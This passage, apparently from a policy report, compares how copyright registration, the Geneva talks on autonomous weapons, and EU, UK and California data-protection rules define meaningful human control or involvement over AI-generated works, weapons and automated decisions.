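A person who puts her own drawing, photograph or story into an AI system, as Kashtanova did for *Rose Enigma*, has to show that the material was hers and that an observer can find it in the output. The Office limited that registration to "unaltered human pictorial authorship that is clearly perceptible in the deposit" (the copy filed with the application), which included details as small as the placement of four leaves.

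Because this protection covers only "unaltered" material, the author keeps less of it the more the system transforms the input. If the changes are light, as when a writer has the system put her first-person story into the third person, nearly all of her plot and wording will survive, so she should keep her copyright.

### One page, layer by layer

Suppose a writer makes a page for a children's book. She writes the text, about a gull that keeps a lighthouse lit during a storm, and uses prompts to generate separate pictures of the lighthouse, the sea and the gull. She leaves the first two alone but repaints the gull by hand, giving it a scarf, ruffled feathers and a worried look. Then she crops the pictures and sets the text around them. Under the Copyright Office's approach, her rights would be roughly as follows.

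| Part of the page | What she owns | What a copier may take |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Her words and the story as she tells it | The bare idea of a gull tending a lighthouse |
| Lighthouse and sea pictures | Nothing | Both pictures, whole |
| Repainted gull | The scarf, feathers and expression she painted | The generated gull underneath, including its pose |
| Layout | Perhaps this particular combination of text and pictures | The general format, such as a picture above two columns |

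The layout is the doubtful part of the writer's claim. Three pictures alone would probably be too few for a compilation. The text is a fourth element, but the congressional report behind the Office's rule gives "a work published with illustrations" as an example of a work with too few elements. Kashtanova, by contrast, could point to eighteen pages of choices. The writer's best argument is that the way she cropped the pictures and fitted the words around them was itself creative.

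She may not need to win that argument, because someone who scans the whole page copies her text and infringes her copyright whether or not she owns the layout. Owning the layout matters only if someone keeps the pictures in their places and writes a new story around them.

Her gull is better protected in practice than in law. A copier may use the generated bird, but if she has published only the repainted version, he would have to remove her paint to get at it. If she had started from her own pencil sketch and let the system colour it, she would also own the pose, as long as it remained recognisable.

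### Disclaimers and records

Copyright arises automatically, but an American owner generally has to register a work before suing over it. An applicant must tell the U.S. Copyright Office if the work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, and briefly describe what the human author contributed. Under the Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance*, issued in March 2023, she claims her own part and excludes the generated part. The writer of the gull page would claim the text, her painting and the arrangement, and exclude the AI-generated images. If she had only used a chatbot to think of plots and then written the story herself, she would have nothing to exclude, because the book would contain none of the chatbot's output.

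An applicant who leaves out the disclaimer can lose protection for more than the AI-generated part. Kashtanova lost the original registration and had to accept a narrower one. Allen refused to exclude the Midjourney material, so he has no registration even for his own edits. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported in July that he was still asking a federal court to overturn the Copyright Office's refusal. A court may also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. In *Copyright Registration for Works Containing AI-Generated Material*, the law firm Jenner & Block advised owners to consider supplementing older registrations that do not mention AI.

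Copyright registration relies heavily on applicants' honesty. Only publicity revealed that Kashtanova and Allen had used AI, and a less well-known applicant might well have kept a registration for the whole work. A defendant in an infringement suit is the person most likely to discover the omission later, because they have a strong reason to look for it.

Good records help at both stages. The Office changed its mind about Keirsey's picture after seeing the video. Invoke, which says it recorded every decision Keirsey made, has a commercial interest in telling artists that they need such records, because it has since developed a tool that produces them for its customers. The most useful record lets an examiner compare the raw output, dated intermediate files, and a layered image file with the hand-painted parts on their own layer. A long list of prompts mostly proves effort. Publishing a thorough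 record, as Invoke did, also shows competitors exactly which parts they may take.

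## Weapons: what states mean by human control over force

Officials who write rules for autonomous weapons have to decide in advance how much control a commander needs, whereas copyright officials can look at a finished picture and ask how much of it came from a person. Even states that agree that human control is needed disagree about whether the law already requires it.

States debate this mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 a working group, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), drafted elements of a possible agreement. It used international humanitarian law, the law of war, as its standard. Under that law, commanders may attack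 only military targets, must avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and must take precautions to spare them. These duties bind people, not machines, so someone must be able to carry them out even when a machine picks the target.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. The word "meaningful" excludes token involvement, such as pressing a fire button whenever a light comes on. Someone who does that takes part in every shot but doesn't control the shooting in any useful sense.

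The main elements of human control over force are predictable technology, informed users, timely intervention and accountability. Suppose a commander wants to destroy mobile radars in a valley and sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its software finds a matching target and then dives on it. If the software sometimes mistakes a television van for a radar, she has to know how often and in what conditions, or she can't foresee what the drone will hit. She also needs to know who and what else is in the valley, since a drone that recognises radars perfectly can still kill a family camping beside one. If refugees enter the valley twenty minutes after launch, she must be able to call the drone back. If it hits them anyway, she or someone above her must be held accountable.

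A commander may need less of one element of control if she has more of another. Little can change while a drone flies for two minutes over empty sea, so the power to recall it matters less. Accountability is different because it gives her no extra power over the drone and makes sense only if she already had some. Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), told the Geneva talks that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is probably the campaigners' best argument. If a court punishes a commander for a strike she could neither foresee nor prevent, the next commander still has no way to avoid the same result.

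The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify how predictable a weapon must be or how much its user must know. This vagueness helped the phrase spread, because states could endorse it without agreeing on a numerical threshold, but it also made the phrase easy for opponents to criticize.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense had issued its own standard a year earlier, in Directive 3000.09 (2012, updated 2023). The directive requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unlike control, judgment doesn't require the machine to respond to the person exercising it. The directive's central requirement also concerns what the weapon allows, and doesn't by itself determine how much thought an officer must give to a particular attack, although the law of war may.

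The American and campaign standards still overlap a good deal. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a military law centre at West Point, interprets the directive to mean that people must be able to understand a system, intervene in it and override it when necessary. The directive also requires realistic testing and legal review. An American commander who sent the drone into the valley should therefore have test results and a way to override it.

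The United States rejects a fixed minimum level of human control. A ship's crew facing a swarm of drones may have seconds to respond and few civilians nearby, while an operator hunting one vehicle in a crowded city may have an hour and thousands of civilians to consider. A minimum strict enough for the city could stop the crew from defending the ship in time, and a looser one that suited the ship would allow recklessness in the city. American delegates add that rigid rules would handicap their forces against enemies who ignore them. In their view, existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, and the people who approve, command and operate the weapon remain accountable.

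This is a good argument against requiring one level of control for every weapon, but the recent Geneva drafts also let control vary with the situation, using the phrase "context-appropriate" judgment and control. The remaining disagreement is over who decides what is appropriate and whether some requirements apply to every state. Under the directive, the department that wants to use the weapon largely decides for itself. The Lieber Institute article, which is sympathetic to the American position, warns that flexible judgment can shrink to nominal oversight when software produces targets faster than people can assess them, as reports from Gaza suggest. It recommends minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

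At the March 2026 session, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a later debate, records Pakistan's delegate arguing that this wording would leave out capacity, because care is a standard of conduct and capacity is an ability to act. An officer who studies every report and then launches a drone that nobody can recall or confine has been careful. She caused the strike, may have understood the risk and will have to answer for it, but she could not change what the drone did after launch.

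The department has also resisted outside limits. When the AI company Anthropic sought contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, it insisted on access for "any lawful use". The department's later agreement with OpenAI referred to the human control requirements in existing policy. Congress may define the standard more precisely, since a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 includes a definition of "appropriate" judgment. The department could not rewrite a statutory definition as it can its own directive.

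### The draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December, counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person set the parameters of its targets. Under Section III, paragraph 6, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary to keep the use and effects of such weapons lawful. Paragraph 7 lists measures states should take to ensure this judgement and control.

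| Measure | What people do | When |
|---|---|---|
| A. Chain of command | Assess whether the weapon's effects will be lawful, with due regard for ethics | Mainly before launch |
| B. Limits on scale | Restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Before launch |
| C. Stable mission parameters | Prevent the system from changing them significantly without a person, including through machine learning during the mission | In the design, and again if a change is needed |
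| D. Deactivation | Switch the weapon off in time, or build it to destroy or disable itself | During the mission, or in the design |
| E. Place and objects | Confine the weapon to a perimeter and use it only against military objects | Before launch |

None of these measures requires a person to approve an individual strike. Deactivation comes closest to live control, but a weapon that disables itself after an hour would also satisfy that measure. A state could apparently follow every measure without anyone controlling the weapon after launch.

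Limits set in advance can still be strict. The commander might confine her drone to radars, to one valley, to the next hour and to three strikes. After the third strike, it would have to return or wait for new permission. Without the cap on strikes, one decision to launch could lead to thirty. In the final week of talks, the chair proposed dropping the number of engagements from the list because the "scale" of an operation already implied it. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted it back. Norway said that a cap that forces users to reauthorise the weapon is a very practical way to keep its results in line with what the commander intended.

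However, the draft sets no numerical limits on area or duration, so a state could choose a perimeter hundreds of kilometres wide and a mission of several weeks, and argue that it could still adequately anticipate the effects. The commander's knowledge of the valley becomes steadily less reliable as the mission goes on, so duration and area matter as much as the quality of her original decision.

The ICRC's view of control explains why limits like these might be enough. Its delegate told the talks that the law of war doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that users must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Nobody controls an artillery shell after firing it, but it lands within a minute or so, roughly where the gunner aimed it. A drone may select its target an hour later and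 several kilometres away, so restricting where and how long it can operate makes it more like the shell.

Earlier drafts had stricter wording. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In the December 2025 version, such control was "needed", and states "should" ensure it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that this version also moved human control from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move could suggest that control was becoming a separate rule, which several states were determined to prevent.

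### Systems that only recommend targets

Sign-off can put a lethal system outside these rules. If software lists targets and an officer approves each one before a separate weapon fires, no weapon has selected and engaged a target without a person's intervention. The arrangement therefore probably falls outside the definition, even if the officer approves everything without reading it. The ordinary law of war still applies to the attack, but the special measures in paragraph 7 don't.

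The definition that states adopted in September 2026 closes part of this gap. The chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, rather than on its primary function or intended purpose, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. A weapon that can find and attack targets by itself would therefore seem to meet the definition even if its users normally keep an approval step switched on. Software that can only make recommendations would still seem to fall outside it.

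The chair also distinguished two ways of choosing targets. The people planning an attack may identify a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation, or they may give the system a category, such as armoured vehicles, and leave it to determine which objects in that category to attack. A weapon can still meet the definition if people choose only the category.

### "Control and human judgment"

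By July 2026, the passage on human control was paragraph 36 of a draft report. During the final week, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", which would leave "human" describing only "judgment".

Britain supported the change because armed forces control their weapons in many ways, only one of which is through a human operator's actions. Israel thought people might read the old phrase as requiring continuous supervision of the weapon. Pakistan replied that only people take control measures, such as setting the area, limiting the duration and keeping the ability to switch the weapon off. If the text left "human" out, someone might conclude that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch, in its statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026),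 also urged states to link "human" to both words.

A boundary programmed into a drone does restrain it when nobody is watching, as the British position implies, but a person had to choose the boundary. The wording therefore matters less if the rest of the paragraph makes clear who is responsible for such choices. Greece accepted the new word order for that reason. The order wasn't entirely new, since the 2024 draft discussed in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) already mentioned "control" in one sentence and "human judgement" in the next. Norway was more reluctant, telling the meeting that "human judgment and control" had itself been a major concession.

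The next sentence of the chair's proposal caused a more serious dispute. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's expected effects that using the weapon would comply with the law. Pakistan feared that this determination would replace control. A state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. An officer's signature on a launch order would then count as control, although it would show only that she had made a prediction.

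Norway objected that a decision before activation isn't always enough. The law requires constant care to spare civilians, which can mean reassessing an attack when circumstances change. Israel, by contrast, worried that states might have to make a human determination before each specific use. It wanted the paragraph to require only that the use be lawful, and to leave the method to states.

Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and leave no time to intervene meaningfully. Norway read the proposal as requiring that people be able to act on a judgment whenever the law requires them to make one, not that they control the weapon constantly. On that reading, an air-defence crew would have to be able to suspend the system if an airliner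 entered the area, but would not have to approve each interception. This answers most of Singapore's objection, although a crew might still fail to see the airliner in time.

Several states were also uneasy about the word "indirectly". Bangladesh said the word must not make human involvement merely remote or procedural, and Nigeria asked for language to exclude nominal or ineffective involvement. Without such language, indirect control could cover anything from a carefully drawn perimeter to a general policy that someone signed years earlier.

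### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus, formally on 4 September, though the talks ran into the early hours of the next day after the chair proposed stopping the clock. The adopted text requires "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer modifies "control" in that phrase, but the report still assigns control to people. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France said the report reaffirmed that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, and Italy noted that they may do so directly or indirectly.

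Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" and named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on weakening it. The report no longer referred to weapon design and development or to ethical considerations, all of which had been in the December text that states discussed in March. It also dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These four technical requirements were not in the December text but were in paragraph 39 of the July draft, and the ICRC had asked states to keep them because it considered them necessary for meaningful control.

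The cuts remove much of what Article 36 meant by predictable technology. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. But understanding is a weaker requirement than predictability, because a commander can understand that her drone behaves erratically. The loss of traceability and explainability matters more after an attack, when investigators want to know why the drone selected the van.

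France also said the report left out limits on a system's power to change its own mission parameters. This may be the most damaging loss for a scheme that relies on advance limits, because such limits do little if the weapon can change them. During the talks, Israel had argued that software may lawfully update itself within constraints that people set beforehand, and had wanted to forbid only changes that would break the law of war. A drone that flies around a storm, for example, changes its route but not what it may attack. But the December draft had already allowed for such changes, since it restricted only significant ones.

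Human Rights Watch also complained that the report refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas the draft had referred to all applicable international law. The chair's summary used a slightly broader phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway had said earlier that similar American wording would also cover human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

Delegations disagreed about how much they had achieved. Austria regretted that a few states had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted that some of the practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control was missing. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance, but said the group had needed more time to agree on when states should review modified systems.

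### No new standard?

According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye said before the report's adoption that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. Türkiye interprets "must" in the report as reflecting duties that a state already has, including under treaties that not every state has joined.

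One state's statement does not determine what the text means for other states. The report isn't binding, and Türkiye made its statement to prevent anyone from later citing the report as evidence of an obligation.

Like Türkiye, the ICRC derives control over effects from existing law and denies that it is a new rule, but the two disagree about what this implies. If existing law requires users to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, then every user must be able to apply the measures on targets, time and area, and the ICRC told the group that all of them were required. Israel sees the listed measures as examples of tools that may help a state comply. Canada likewise did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Pakistan preferred mandatory wording, but said that if states could not make the list mandatory, they should at least not make it optional.

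States can agree that they need control while disagreeing about whether a commander breaks any rule by omitting a time limit. On the Israeli reading, she breaks none unless the attack itself is unlawful, while the ICRC's reading is that she shouldn't launch a weapon if she can't limit how long it operates.

### The Review Conference

In November 2026, the CCW's Review Conference took up whether rules on autonomous weapons should be legally binding. By the conference's midpoint, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had listed 98 states in favor, equal to about three-quarters of the number of parties to the treaty. This majority couldn't impose its preference because the conference decides by consensus.

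The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, after some states had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, so the parties have not decided whether the text will be binding. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch found it disappointing.

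### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It called human control important for keeping attacks lawful but wanted each state to choose its own methods. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. If a particular weapon does so, for example by identifying tanks more accurately than an exhausted gunner, requiring the gunner to confirm every target could lead to more civilian deaths. This is the strongest reason to judge weapons by their results instead of by the amount of human involvement.

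The law requires an attacker to do more than identify a target correctly. Software may correctly recognise a tank without being able to determine how many people are sheltering next to it, or whether destroying it is worth their lives. And if each state chooses its own form of control, outsiders have little basis for objecting that a particular choice was inadequate until something has gone wrong.

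The ICRC doesn't think restating existing law will be enough. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. As an example of a target that is not military by nature, it gives a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus is a lawful target during the journey, but it becomes a civilian object again when it returns to normal service. A commander could correctly add it to a drone's target list in the morning, and the listing could be wrong by the afternoon. The December draft restricted targets to military objects, but the July draft did not.

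The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and this can happen in an instant. Limiting a drone's area and flight time therefore helps much less with soldiers than with tanks. Human Rights Watch also supports a ban, but told states in September that the ban could wait for negotiations, because campaigners wanted states to adopt the existing draft first.

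These proposals weaken the American argument that the right amount of control varies too much for a fixed rule, because some of the variation is predictable. A commander can reasonably authorise an attack on a warship in advance because it will still be a warship in an hour, but she can't know whether a particular soldier will still be fighting when the drone reaches him.

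## Decisions about people: when does human involvement count?

The weapons drafts would require commanders to keep some control in every attack. Data protection law instead gives people extra rights when nobody had enough control over a decision about them. If a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, the applicant can often demand that a person look at the case, but that right doesn't arise if a loan officer considered the whole file before refusing.

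An organisation can therefore avoid these rules by adding a human reviewer, and the cheapest reviewer is one who agrees with everything. If such a reviewer counted as human involvement under the law, the applicant would be worse off than if the software had openly rejected her, because she would get neither a real review nor the right to ask for one. The protection these rules offer therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as involvement. General duties such as fairness and accuracy apply with or without a reviewer, but they don't guarantee anyone a human decision.

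### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22's restriction on solely automated decisions applies only if the decision has legal effects for someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects.

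According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a French law of 1978 already barred courts from basing judgments of people's behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 22 is less absolute, because it lets an organisation automate a significant decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

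The GDPR doesn't define "solely", but in 2017 Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines rejecting a literal reading, which would let an organisation avoid Article 22 by having someone click "confirm". The guidelines, as quoted by Rijo, say human involvement must not be "a token review". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A 2019 Mondaq summary adds that reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and weigh any additional factors.

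The guidelines also treat Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), would recast the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. But the proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would make it easier to automate decisions openly without settling what a reviewer has to do. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the package on 21 October, and negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

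### When a score decides the case

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a loan applicant a low score, and the bank then refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA, the credit agency that calculated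 it, would not have had to explain anything.

This test concerns the influence of the score, whereas the 2017 guidelines concern the conduct of the reviewer, so the two can give different results. Suppose a loan officer reads every file carefully and follows the score in 98 cases out of 100 because it is usually the best evidence she has. Under the guidelines, she is involved in each decision. Under *SCHUFA*, the agency may still have taken an automated decision of its own, because her bank relies so heavily on the score. The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer approves scores without thought, since a careful reader would also agree with an accurate score most of the time.

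A later judgment made the classification more useful to applicants. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the same court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to an authority or a court rather than refuse to answer. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

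### Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss several drivers was little more than symbolic. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company said that a specialist team in Kraków had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. But Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the company dismissed them. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court held that Article 22 also covered the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola's software assigned to drivers.

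The Uber ruling put the burden of proof on the company. This matters because a driver can't see what happens in a review office in another country. If the company only had to say that someone had looked, few drivers could prove otherwise.

The Dutch data protection authority decided an easier case in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations.

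Permanent removal for fraud, the kind of decision the Kraków team was said to review, isn't on that list. The fine therefore adds little on how thorough a review must be, but it does show that timing matters. A driver loses income from the moment the software suspends the account, even if somebody examines the case properly the next day. The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has since stopped the violations, but it has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a company spokesperson told Reuters that Uber's policies include human reviews. The appeal may therefore depend on what those reviews consisted of.

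### The United Kingdom's new wording

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles don't apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Regulators had previously read this test into the word "solely", and Parliament put it in the statute.

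The Act also changed the rules for decisions that count as automated. Most organisations may now automate significant decisions as long as they inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A British employer therefore has less reason than a French one to use a nominal reviewer, because a decision it admits is automated no longer has to fit a narrow exception. Using one could still save it money on notices and appeals.

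The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect the outcome, and should have the ability to influence it and the discretion and authority to alter it. She also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data behind the decision. The list isn't exhaustive, but reviewers should apply it every time they make a decision about a person. Checking only a few cases isn't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

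In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. In another, a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer objects. The ICO doesn't count this, because the decision has already taken effect. The HR example would be more useful if the ICO explained what the manager's review involved. If she only confirms the number of late arrivals, she hasn't judged whether a warning is fair. To do that, she would also have to find out whether the employee had permission to come in late.

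Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because design happens before anyone applies. In the weapons talks, many states were willing to treat limits set before launch as a form of control. The ICO accepts something similar only for simple rules that leave nothing to evaluate. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards it takes, software that rejects other cards is carrying out a decision a person has already made. When software weighs someone's history or behaviour, the ICO treats the outcome as a new decision.

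The requirement to understand the system's logic could exclude many reviewers. When the ICO first wrote about this in 2019, the law firm blog Data Protection Report (2019) warned that machine-learning systems might be too hard to interpret for anyone to review them as the regulator wanted, so many would count as solely automated however hard the reviewer tried. The new draft likewise warns that reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge complex profiling (automated evaluation of someone's characteristics). But a recruiter can read an application herself and disagree with its score without tracing how a neural network produced it. She mainly needs to know where the system tends to go wrong, for example that it marks down people who write in a second language.

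The ICO does not seem to have finalised the guidance yet. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, as Inside Privacy noted, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is finished. The final text will also inform a statutory code of practice, which should carry more weight than guidance alone.

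### What British employers were doing

Along with the draft, the ICO published what it had learned from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager saw the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

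In the ICO's case study, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of their answers. She is trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds, who most need a second look, before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button herself. Two applicants for the same job can therefore fall under different rules.

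Employers buy these tools to save labour, and the ICO's *Key findings* describes a tension between that aim and involving a human in each decision about each candidate at each stage. In another of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs.

Employers who thought they weren't automating decisions hadn't put the required safeguards in place. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on. But candidates who don't know that software rejected them have little reason to use those procedures, and most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too vague for candidates to find out.

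These findings come from employers who volunteered. Volunteers are probably more confident than average about their compliance, so other employers' practices may well be worse. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* also stresses that the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation. The exercise didn't examine whether the tools had rejected good candidates.

The findings also cast doubt on official figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10 per cent of large ones. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infer that true use is low because people remain involved. The recruitment report suggests another explanation, that some of those organisations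 have misclassified their systems. A firm that wrongly believes its managers are reviewing decisions will answer a survey as confidently as one whose managers are.

### California's definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define what counts as human involvement. They cover technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

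A reviewer has to meet all of these conditions. A senior manager who could overrule the system but never reads the files doesn't count as involved, and neither does an assistant who reads everything but has to follow the score. The definition is shorter than the ICO's list and doesn't expressly mention timing or records, though a person can hardly "make or change" a decision that has already taken effect.

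The California Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on 22 September 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025), and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions, Rijo reports. They will then have to notify people before using the technology for significant decisions, explain on request how they used it and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules apply only to businesses, so they would not cover a state welfare office that automated its refusals, whereas the GDPR also covers public bodies.

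Campaigners think the agency conceded too much. Consumer Watchdog objected in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* that late edits to the rules had removed technology that merely facilitates a decision. It predicted that companies would avoid the rules by claiming that people monitor their systems, "but in name only". The law firm Ogletree did tell employers that they could use technology that merely facilitates decisions without triggering the definition, and so avoid "burdensome compliance activities".

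The definition reasonably addresses the fear of monitoring in name only, since someone who analyses nothing doesn't count as involved. The objection to the narrower wording is harder to answer. California's rules don't cover a score that an attentive reviewer follows in nearly every case, as long as she does the analysis, but the credit agency that produced the score might well fall under Article 22 because of *SCHUFA*.

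### A recruiter who opens one file in twenty

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and software scores each applicant's written answers out of 100. The recruiter rejects the 1,600 people who score below 60. Before the rejections go out, she carefully reads 80 of their files, or one in twenty. She understands the tool and may advance anyone she likes. Her employer says that a trained person with full authority supervises the process.

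That is true of the process but not of most of the decisions. Nobody considered the other 1,520 applicants before rejecting them, and all three sets of rules apply to the decision about each person. The ICO's draft says this most directly, in its remark about spot-checking. Under California's rules, the recruiter has the required knowledge and authority but didn't analyse those 1,520 outputs. The European guidelines don't discuss her exact ratio, but if a token review of a file isn't enough, skipping the review isn't either.

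The ICO accepts that software only carries out a person's rule when it applies what recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether an applicant has the legal right to work in the UK, because the system only enforces a fixed requirement. An employer could make the same argument about a cut-off of 60, which is also fixed and chosen by a person. But in that case the recruiter left the software to evaluate each applicant's answers and produce the score that it compares with 60.

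| Law | Status of the 1,520 unopened rejections | What the employer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Solely automated | Fit within an exception, then usually offer human intervention and a way to contest |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated | Inform applicants, hear their representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest |
| California, from January 2027 | Made by automated decision technology | Give notice and access to information, and allow opt-outs unless an exception applies |

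The employer's position is weakest in the EU. It could hardly rely on consent, since few applicants would feel free to refuse. The 2017 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist before it can offer anyone a contract, but that argument is much less persuasive for 2,000. If an outside company supplied the scores, that company might also have made automated decisions of its own, because the recruiter draws on the scores about as strongly as possible.

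She was meaningfully involved in rejecting the 80 applicants whose files she read, because she considered them before deciding and was free to change the result. If company policy had forbidden her to advance anyone who scored below 60, reading those files would not have made her involvement meaningful.

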